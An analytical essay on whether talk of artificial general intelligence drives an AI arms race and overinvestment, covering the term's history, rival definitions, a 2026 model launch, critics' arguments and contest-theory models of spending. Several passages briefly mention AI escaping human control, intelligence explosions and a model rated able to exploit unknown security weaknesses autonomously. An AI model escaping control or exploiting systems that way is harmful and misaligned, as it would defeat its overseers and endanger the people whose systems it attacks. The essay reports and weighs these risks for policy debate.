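# Whether talk of AGI fuels an AI arms race and inflated investment

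## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though no definition has won general agreement. Several leading AI companies have named it as their goal. Critics say that talk of AGI pushes companies and governments to race one another towards a single goal, and that it leads investors to expect far too much. Others reply that AI would bring the same rewards, rivalry and growth in ability whatever people called it.

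### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland that warned of a new arms race. Most of the paper concerns assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products molecule by molecule and also copy themselves. A country that had them could multiply its arsenal in days, which would make it dangerous for a rival to start late. Gubrud then argued that advanced AI could lead to much the same trouble on its own. People limit how fast a country can arm because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Computers able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle would remove that limit. He accordingly defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and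 speed", reason with general knowledge, and can fill nearly any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind.

The term spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rather than through the paper, which he learned of only years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers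 already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind does have one.

The book came out in 2005, and a small group of researchers outside the mainstream adopted the name. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". The label was therefore in use for years before anybody raced or spent much because of it. It could not fuel a race or heavy investment while few people with money or power thought such a machine was near.

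### Definitions that pull apart

Most discussions of AGI start from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging", for systems that match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman". METR's *AGI*, a short comparison of definitions by a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini already counted as "Emerging AGI" on that scale. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on how the meaning has shifted, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can earn $100 billion in profits.

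These definitions describe different systems. A 2023 chatbot is at the lowest level of DeepMind's scale but falls far short of the charter's definition. A company might earn $100 billion by selling a modest assistant to a huge number of customers, even if people still did most jobs better. A lab might also build a system that outperforms people at most work but earn little from it because competitors sell the same thing at cost.

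This became a practical problem when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal declaration. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch results left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for economic work, which is central to the charter's definition of AGI.

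"Hype" in this dispute means expectations that run beyond the available evidence, and people can hold such expectations about a technology that works extremely well. Astra, for example, operates browsers, spreadsheets and design programs directly. It can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return, and it helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. TechSpot reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of tests of how well a system picks up unfamiliar tasks, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that take professional mathematicians hours or longer. OpenAI also rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Goertzel, who has used it, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative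 spark.

### The label, the threshold idea and the prize belief

Much of the argument over "AGI talk" goes wrong because people use the phrase for three different things. The first is the label "AGI" itself. The second is the threshold belief, that AI progress contains one identifiable point after which its effects change abruptly. The third is the prize belief, that whoever crosses that point first gains a large and lasting advantage.

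People do hold these separately. Gubrud, the first person on record to use the label, expected AI to develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which leaves no obvious threshold. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". At the end of the essay at jasmi.news, the writer rejects the all-or-nothing view as misleading but decides to keep saying "building AGI" as a handy shorthand. A group of researchers goes further and argues in a position paper that the field should give up AGI as its goal.

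The idea of a threshold is older than the term "AGI". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a slide "toward the edge", beyond which even careful extrapolation leads to the unknowable. A company can also compete hard without using the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds "AGI" too religious and prefers "powerful AI", but he has kept much of what critics object to. According to jasmi.news, Anthropic means to win the race by automating AI research before others do.

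The OpenAI charter combines the label and the threshold idea but conflicts with the prize belief. In it, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise makes sense only if AGI is a recognisable threshold that a rival can be close to, and if OpenAI has aims more important than reaching it first.

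Framing means presenting a matter so that some of its features stand out and others recede. Astra was framed in two ways on the day it launched. Brockman spoke of an era. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the launch materials called Astra "the world's best computer use model". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the first draws attention to who got there first, while the second encourages customers to compare prices.

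### The two charges

Critics rarely lay out the race charge in full. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. Companies and officials adopt one noun, "AGI", for the goal of the whole field.
2. One noun suggests one event, so they come to think of progress as leading up to a threshold.
3. An event has a first arrival, and they conclude that the first to arrive will keep a decisive advantage.
4. Each competitor then speeds up for fear of losing to the others, and cuts back on testing and other precautions.

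Many people describe the end of this chain. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes developers as "racing toward this elusive endpoint". Evidence for the links in between is much harder to find, and the step from threshold to prize looks especially weak. Gubrud himself doubted that step. Writing about assemblers, he reasoned that the cost of developing them rises steeply the earlier a country tries, so a lead of a few years would be enormously expensive and others would soon follow more cheaply. He thought it implausible that any nation would gain a decisive advantage.

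He still expected an arms race, and he called rivals' fear that someone might gain such an advantage the most compelling reason to expect one. A government that puts the chance of a decisive prize at one in twenty may still race as hard as it can, because of what it would lose if someone else won. So when officials deny believing in the prize, their denial doesn't show that the prize has no influence on them.

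The investment charge starts from the same word and takes another route:

1. A company presents its work as a step towards AGI.
2. Investors stop comparing the expected payoff with sales of software and start comparing it with the value of most human work.
3. They put a higher value on the company.
4. The company raises money at that value and spends it on chips, data centres and staff.

The arithmetic at the third link shows why a vague word might matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor gives a company a 1% chance of a payoff worth $20 trillion. The expected payoff is $200 billion, before any allowance for delay. If the right probability is 0.1%, the expected payoff falls to $20 billion. It is hard to show which probability is correct, especially when nobody can say what would count as success.

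Hanna and Bender (2025) make the charge most bluntly in *The Myth of AGI*. They call the term "a vague signifier" that technology executives use as cover to collect billions in private capital and, worse in their view, public money. They open by quoting Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment firm SoftBank, who said "AGI is coming very, very soon" at the White House announcement of the Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025. Musser also writes that the term has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". The quotation from Son shows that people use the word while announcing enormous sums, but not that they would have announced smaller ones without it. Son may have used the word because he had already decided to spend.

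Critics who call the investment "inflated" claim both that the term "AGI" raised expectations and that it raised them too far. They have to prove both, because even vast spending caused entirely by the term would not be inflated if the returns turned out to justify it.

The chains also reinforce each other. Money raised on the promise of AGI pays for faster development. An investor who holds the prize belief will pay more for whichever company seems to be ahead, since the runners-up may get little.

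### The reply, in three strengths

The strongest version of the reply is that the word "AGI" has no effect. Companies want revenue, governments want economic and military strength, and better AI offers both. Amodei's preference for "powerful AI" fits this view, since Anthropic still competes even though he avoids the word. But this is weak support, because he changed the label and kept the idea of a threshold, which may be what fuels the race and inflates investment.

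In a milder version of this view, the word has some influence, but incentives matter far more. Goertzel, who has more reason than most to know, says that terminology is a boring subject but in practice "makes a lot more difference than it 'should'". A name can help unite a field, attract recruits and draw press coverage. Siegler reads the Astra launch as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term, and firms presumably use marketing terms because they help sell something. On this view, the word might slightly affect a news cycle or a funding round, but the size of the market and the presence of rivals determine how much anyone builds.

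The remaining version is that the word refers to something real. If AI that can stand in for people across nearly all work would change the world abruptly, then racing and heavy spending are responses to that fact rather than to the word. METR mentions one argument for such an abrupt change, which is that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research and so speed up the remaining progress. Gubrud's point about military production is another, because a process that still needs a few people is still limited by them. People who argue this way concede more to the critics than is usually noticed. They agree that a threshold leads to a prize and a prize to a race, and disagree only about whether the threshold is real.

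### What evidence could settle it

These positions differ on what the same rivals would do with the same technology if they used a different word for it or held a different idea of it. The word and the idea can change separately. Amodei renamed AGI but kept the idea of a threshold, while the DeepMind researchers kept the word and used levels to describe a gradual climb. President Trump has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general since September 2026, which is a change of word on a much larger scale.

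If the term "AGI" has no effect, replacing it with another should leave opinions, prices and budgets unchanged. If it matters a little, replacing it should change poll answers and perhaps move a share price for a day or two, but hardly affect construction plans. If the charges are right, spending and haste should fall when fewer people believe in a threshold, even if the technology keeps improving. And if there is a real threshold, behaviour should depend on what the systems can do, so a leap in ability should set off a scramble even among people who have never used the term.

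Talk of AGI and spending on AI have both grown enormously, but this doesn't help decide between these accounts, because better systems encourage both. Cases where use of the term changed but the technology did not are much better evidence, though they are rarely clean. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement of the company's aims by its chief executive, and TechRadar noticed that it mentioned AGI only in passing. Just over four months later the company released Astra, the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI was still building at scale while saying less about AGI, but it had committed itself to Stargate more than a year before, so a few quiet months could hardly have altered the plan. The statement's promises were no smaller, either. *Our principles* says that what people will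 do with AI "will dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity, and an investor could justify a very large valuation on that claim without any mention of AGI.

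## Arguments for and against the idea of a single AGI threshold

The claim that talk of AGI fuels an arms race depends on people going from hearing the term to believing in a threshold, and then to believing there is a prize for crossing it first. Critics of AGI talk mostly dispute the threshold, but several of their best arguments are stronger against the prize.

### Whether everyone means the same goal

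Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six obstacles to choosing good research goals, which they call "traps". They argue that AGI talk makes each trap worse, but they do not claim that it created any of them.

Two of the six bear on racing and investment. The Illusion of Consensus arises when people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The paper's main argument is about research, not arms races, but this idea is easy to extend to them. A company that hears a rival announce that AGI is close will tend to assume that the rival is close to building what the company itself wants, when the rival may only mean a system that earns $100 billion. Investors can make the same mistake when they rank companies by how close they are to AGI, since each company defines it differently.

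In the Goal Lottery, luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI as an example, because it makes economic value the measure of success. They also cite the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's systems, while industry committed heavily to "expert systems", programs that follow hand-written rules. This second example supports the critics less than it seems to, because the expert-systems boom came in the 1980s, before anyone is known to have used the term "AGI", so an industry can evidently commit to a poor goal without the term.

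The remaining four traps concern the quality of research and who takes part in it:

- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices.
- Generality Debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized Exclusion: whole communities and academic disciplines have no say in the goals.

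All four problems could be serious without leading anyone to rush development or overinvest. The last does involve money, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that few outside the largest companies can afford the computing power that work on AGI requires. But their objection concerns who holds the resources, and it would still apply if total investment were half as large.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that work on better definitions of AGI, such as DeepMind's levels, may avoid some of the traps, but they still reject AGI as a goal. This is partly because people want a single guiding goal to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals at once. They also think people expect so much from "intelligence" and "generality" that no careful definition could limit those expectations. Interested parties can therefore project utopia or disaster onto AGI "in ways that support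 their calls for more power and resources". That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much power or money anyone gained this way.

### Whether anyone could tell when it arrived

An AGI threshold could exist even if people disagree about how to define it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the stronger claim that there is no level of ability at which AI's effects suddenly change. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and because the weapon had immediate consequences, first for the war and then for the world order. In their view, the arrival of AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediately consequential.

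They consider three ways of defining AGI. The charter defines it by its effects on the world, which is what they care about, but they point out that this does not describe an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle. Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which are very hard to observe. Most definitions rely on behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores, and developers can raise those without making their systems more useful.

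When OpenAI released its o3 model in spring 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Writing just after the release, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that if AGI were as momentous as people expect, its arrival should be obvious.

People can disagree about the year AGI arrived and still agree that the world before and the world after are very different. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. The region has no agreed edge, so the passengers could argue about the minute they entered it, but none of them would confuse Oakland with Nevada. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a speaker who expects that people won't agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived.

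This is a good answer to anyone who calls AGI meaningless, but it is much less useful for justifying a race. If two companies entered the vague region four months apart, while reasonable people disagreed by two years about where it begins, nobody could say who got there first. There would also be no exact point at which the winner gained something special. Any prize would have to come from being far enough ahead of the runner-up to matter.

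The atomic bomb had an unusually sharp threshold, yet the American monopoly on it lasted only four years.

### How fast knowledge and use spread

Critics argue that a lead in AI would not last long, because knowledge of how to build it moves between companies and countries in months. They also argue that a lead would not be worth much while it lasted, because diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use, takes decades.

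In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect cases in which a leader's advances helped its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it within four months. Competitors can also train their models on the output of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too, rather than widen its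 lead.

The best counterexamples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. A few firms and countries have led in these technologies for decades because they have factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a research paper. AI is partly similar because it runs on those chips. Ideas spread faster than computing power, so the argument is weaker where followers lack computing power.

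Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to reach their full economic effect, because firms had to develop products, retrain people and reorganise their work, and governments had to write new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long. They therefore argue that the country that uses AI best will gain the most from it, whoever invents it. When they wrote, they judged Chinese companies to be at most 6 to 12 months behind on models, but saw China as well behind the United States in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. They considered the lead in these areas to be the real American advantage.

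*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes a similar case. Nikolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was the American company Ford, which dominated because of better production rather than better engines.

The price of AI gives this argument some support. Huxiu's *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026), a Chinese digest of an essay by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, reports that Chinese AI companies invest about a tenth as much as the American technology giants but sell models of nearly the same quality at about 1% of the price. It also reports that Chinese models handle almost two-thirds of the world's AI use, measured by the amount of text processed. On those figures, the countries and companies that spend the most on the frontier have not kept others from competing.

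Astra's launch results made some of the critics' supporting evidence look dated. A little over a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had remarked that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, and *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* had listed shallow reasoning and brittle generalisation among the failings of the best models. Neither of the critics' main arguments depends on models staying weak, though, and one year of surprising progress does not necessarily refute a claim about decades.

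The argument from diffusion has a more serious gap. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AGI would bring a sudden economic advantage, but a poor reason to doubt a military one. An economy absorbs technology slowly because millions of organisations have to change, while a spy agency that wants to break into a rival's networks only has to change itself. This is already a concern, given OpenAI's own rating of Astra's hacking ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to fears of this sort by separating capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant it by deciding what it may do. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will slip out of control at some level of ability, but it doesn't address the risk that a government will grant the power on purpose.

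### What a finish line does to policy

Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor rather than to the word "AGI". A race has a finish line, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages people to think AI development has one too by comparing it with the space race. Reaching the Moon was a single event, whereas military AI, they argue, is a steady accumulation of dangerous abilities with no last step. They say the only way to win such a contest for good would be to conquer the other side or permanently disable it.

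Belief in a finish line changes how governments weigh trade-offs. They usually weigh the benefits of a new drug or chemical plant against its dangers. But an official who believes that everything depends on reaching AGI first will see a three-month safety test as a three-month advantage for China that no benefit of the test could outweigh. Arbel and Tokson call this treating every policy choice as "a zero-sum sprint". They expect that without the race metaphor, companies would still compete hard but would take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. They offer no example of a government that dropped the metaphor and got this result.

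*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* warns of a different risk, that the United States will sprint after something that may not exist and fall behind in using the AI that does. Its remedies include AI training for public employees, better government data systems and more computing power for university researchers. None of these would slow AI development. The two analysts want America to win the AI race by running it as a marathon, and they acknowledge that some of the best policies for leading in AI today would also bring more advanced systems sooner. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also reject the idea of a single sprint to AGI. They describe at least five races, including one to integrate AI into the economy and another to shape the global technology market.

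Giving up the idea of a single AGI threshold would not obviously calm the arms race, since governments could run several races instead of one. Some writers reject the threshold entirely and still want to beat China. Giving it up might well change what countries compete over, though, and might even make the competition safer, because a lead in everyday use depends on systems that customers trust.

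### Vagueness and money

The argument that talk of AGI inflates investment depends on the term being vague, not on there being a single threshold. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likens the excitement over AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world and complains that the definitions are "all over the map". Without a clear definition, a prediction of AGI is hard to disprove, so a company can keep raising money on it for years.

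The same vagueness also makes it easier for companies to claim they have reached AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have promised AGI within a few years and so have enormous incentives to declare that some coming system qualifies. They suggest that part of the companies' value may rest on this promise, so failing to deliver could burst a bubble. Hanna and Bender worry about public priorities as well as private capital. They describe claims of AGI as "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", because people who expect a machine to bring abundance can argue for dropping other scientific and social work until it arrives.

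These writers explain how a vague word could help raise money, but it is harder to say how much it does. Investors can also notice the vagueness and value a company less for it. When OpenAI and Microsoft needed the word to have consequences in an agreement, they tied it to a profit figure. According to Huxiu's digest, Allison lists three forces behind America's bet on AI, and only one is the belief that reaching AGI first brings decisive advantage. The others are companies' pursuit of trillions of dollars and the government's hope that higher productivity will ease its debts.

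Even with a precise definition of AGI, a lab that builds it may earn only ordinary profits if know-how leaks and customers switch freely between models, as Arbel and Tokson expect. An investor who pays an extraordinary price for a share in one lab must therefore believe both that AGI is near and that this lab will keep much of the value AGI creates. So the claim that talk of AGI inflates investment, like the claim that it fuels an arms race, relies on something close to the belief that AGI is a prize to be won.

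### When AI does the research

The best argument that a lead in AI could be decisive is that AI may speed up AI research. If better systems help build still better ones, each advance speeds up the next, which might lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A short lead could then matter a great deal.

Someone can accept that China is only months behind and still think that those months could decide everything, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability if progress speeds up. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, and that a follower travels the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). In an invented example, a six-month lead and a doubling time of a year put the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead becomes a factor of 64, even though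 the follower hasn't slowed down.

Doubters can dispute either number. On the doubling time, Arbel and Tokson argue that diminishing returns are the norm in technology, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some abilities may require real-world data, which takes time to collect, and that researchers concentrate on popular ideas and miss the important ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are less sure, because returns to computing power and data may diminish while algorithms keep improving, with each system finding cheaper ways to train the next. Those gains might also diminish, but nobody knows how soon.

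Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a lead in AI may be short because a rival can steal it. They report that most observers put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where the highest level means being able to hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival with the skill and chips to use a stolen model could copy it in an afternoon and wipe out a lead that took a year to build.

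Evidence from 2026 supports the first stage of the argument more than the last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the early stages of this feedback are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in 2025 that AI was automating a significant portion of AI research. But even if agents wrote nearly all of a lab's code, its progress could still be limited by experiments and the chips to run them. A decisive lead would require the doubling time itself to shrink, and to do so for the leader well before everyone else.

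Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong here, and that self-improving AI might cause sudden changes even if most of the economy adapts slowly. They want early warning systems for self-improving AI. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a system could qualify as AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse. That leaves the AGI label with little purpose, but they still make a large concession by accepting that AI progress may have a threshold, at the point where AI can carry out AI research on its own.

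The reasons for racing to build advanced AI do not depend on the term "AGI", which counts against the view that the term itself drives the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly found readers in American policy circles, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". People who share this expectation reason that AI could replace most labour, that this would speed up growth and technology, and that a richer and more advanced country can overpower its rivals. Each of these steps may be wrong.

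### Accepting the threshold and refusing to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume for most of their argument that AGI is feasible soon and could give its owner the means to dominate the world. They still conclude that racing to build it is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, having sole control of it brings a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or probably will. They then use a small payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. Each column below gives the value to one side.

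| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the supporters' version, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 0. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

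The drop from 2 to 1 reflects the dangers of a shared race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several independent dangers, including AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, and an attack by a country that fears losing the race. Solving how to make AI follow instructions would address only the first. Speed also harms safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more dangerous ones replace them.

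The drop from 4 to 3 reflects doubt about the value of winning the race. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, at some level of ability, the leader could defeat any rival one level below. Winning may require a much larger gap, so that level 30 beats level 15 but not level 29. A rival who saw such a gap opening might also steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If the gap opened through an intelligence explosion, the leader would be at greater risk of losing control of its own systems, and then no human would win.

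Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column. This is true of strict dominance, but a nervous government could still choose to race, because racing there does exactly as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival doesn't. The answer would change if the payoffs reflected a point they raise only in a footnote, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If the bottom row had −1 instead of 1, restraint would never do worse than racing. The dispute then depends on whether a race that both sides run is more dangerous than losing one.

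AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a rival army must also think that losing control of it would be a catastrophe, so people racing for that power can't easily dismiss the danger as science fiction.

Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They see three dangers in a race: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control to the machines. Aschenbrenner had argued that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of that lead to slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not strike first and that the American government at the time would use its lead for safety.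 They doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over its data centres, but they think a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still destroy the winner, and winning would bring a far smaller advantage than Aschenbrenner supposed. Rendall and colleagues answer that the belief that superintelligence threatens nuclear forces can be dangerous even if it is false, because a government that fears for its weapons may be quick to use them in a crisis.

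Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever anyone else does. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race because it shows that the country believes the prize is real. Arbel and Tokson make the same point about the race metaphor, which they describe as self-fulfilling. Much therefore depends on what China is actually doing, which is a matter of evidence rather than argument.

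The idea of a single AGI threshold does not imply a race. A race depends mostly on the belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without such an advantage there would be nothing to call an AGI race, because the losers could catch up in time. Even that belief does not imply a race unless a government also believes that its rival will race regardless and that losing to it would be worse than the dangers of racing. A government could hold all three beliefs without ever using the term "AGI", and a better definition of the term would not weaken any of them.

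## Models of technology races and the size of the prize

If belief in a decisive prize drives an AI race, competitors should race less when that belief weakens. Economists can calculate how much less with a simple model called a contest, in which rivals spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. *An Introduction to Contests*, a recent textbook, applies this model to sports, bids for contracts and patent races.

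### How spending follows the prize gap

Corchón's *The theory of contests* starts with two competitors, using the example of political parties that buy advertising. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort, so if one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*).

What matters to each side is the prize gap, *G*, the difference between what it expects from winning and what it expects from losing. Its expected gain from competing is:

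*G* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A little extra spending raises its chance of winning at a rate of *y*/(*x* + *y*)². It should keep spending until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of expected gain:

*G* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

If both sides see the same gap, they spend the same amount. Setting *y* equal to *x* turns the equation into *G*/(4*x*) = 1, so each side spends *G*/4, a quarter of the prize gap.

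In this model, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing affect spending equally. A government that expects to gain 160 if it wins and nothing if it loses will spend 40, as will one that expects to gain 100 if it wins and suffer a loss of 60 if it loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the ordinary competition in AI is worth 40 more than losing it. There may also be a threshold that adds a prize of 400 for whoever crosses it first. If both sides think this prize has a probability of 0.3, the expected gap between winning and losing is 40 + 0.3 × 400 = 160. The table shows what happens when beliefs change.

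| What the two sides believe | Prize gaps | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the threshold prize a probability of 0.3 | 160 and 160 | 40 and 40 |
| Both stop saying "AGI" but still believe 0.3 | 160 and 160 | 40 and 40 |
| Both lower the probability to 0.1 | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 |
| Both stop believing in the threshold prize | 40 and 40 | 10 and 10 |
| One still believes 0.3, the other only 0.1 | 160 and 80 | 35.6 and 17.8 |

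Dropping the word "AGI" has no effect on spending unless it changes the belief. Dropping the belief entirely removes three quarters of the spending, and the rest comes from ordinary rivalry. If the ordinary gap is 150 and the threshold adds only 10, the critics' remedy would achieve almost nothing.

The last row matters for governments that worry about being the only one to calm down. When the gaps differ, each side spends its own gap squared times the other's gap, divided by the square of the two gaps' sum. The doubter's chance of winning drops from a half to a third, which hurts it if the believer turns out to be right. But the believer also spends a little less, because its opponent is weaker. Total spending falls from 80 to about 53. This drop is two thirds as large as it would be if both sides changed their minds.

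Limits on spending can hide a change in belief. If neither side could buy more than 15 units' worth of chips, both would spend 15 whether they gave the threshold prize a probability of 0.3 or 0.1. Spending would fall only if the probability dropped below 0.05. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore make belief in the prize seem to have no effect on spending, when it is more than strong enough to keep spending at the limit.

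Corchón also covers contests with more competitors and contests in which effort is less decisive. With *n* equal competitors, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the gap. Two competitors therefore spend half of the gap in total, while three spend two thirds, or 2/9 each. So excitement about AGI can raise total spending by attracting new companies, even if nobody already in the race thinks the prize is bigger. Competitors spend less when luck matters more. In one version, where the chances of winning depend on the square root of effort, two competitors each spend an eighth of the gap instead of a quarter.

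### One finish line or many steps

The contest above has one round and one prize, and economists who study patent races began with similar models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace the field from models around 1980, in which each firm makes a single investment choice, to later ones in which firms watch their rivals' progress and respond. In these later models, laggards can leapfrog the leader or become discouraged.

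The contest formula can show how falling behind discourages spending. Suppose that the prize gap is still 160, but the first side to win two stages takes the prize. If the sides are level with one stage left, each spends 40 for a half chance of 160, so reaching that point is worth 40 to each. If one side is a stage ahead, it has much more at stake in the next stage than its rival. The leader gets 160 if it wins and a position worth 40 if it loses, a gap of 120, while the follower can gain only the position worth 40. The leader therefore spends 22.5 and the follower 7.5, down from about 26 each in the first stage. If the follower catches up, both raise their spending to 40.

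Competition for a single prize is therefore fiercest when the sides are close, and an early lead can reduce it. But dividing the race into stages raises each side's expected total spending from 40 in a single round to about 51.

If every step carries its own reward, however, each side spends 10 on each of four contests with a gap of 40. That totals 40, the same as for one contest with a gap of 160. Replacing the single AGI threshold with several races, as Kahl and Mitre do, should therefore lower total spending only if the total at stake falls too. The benefit of separate contests is that a company that delays a release for testing risks losing a prize of 40 rather than 160, and starts level in the next contest.

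Many patent-race models also assume that the losing firm simply drops out. The Michigan Law Review's *Publish or Perish* criticises this assumption, because a firm that is about to lose can publish its findings and so stop its rival from obtaining a patent. Similarly, an AI company that is behind can release its model for anyone to use, which can shrink the prize even if the company doesn't win it.

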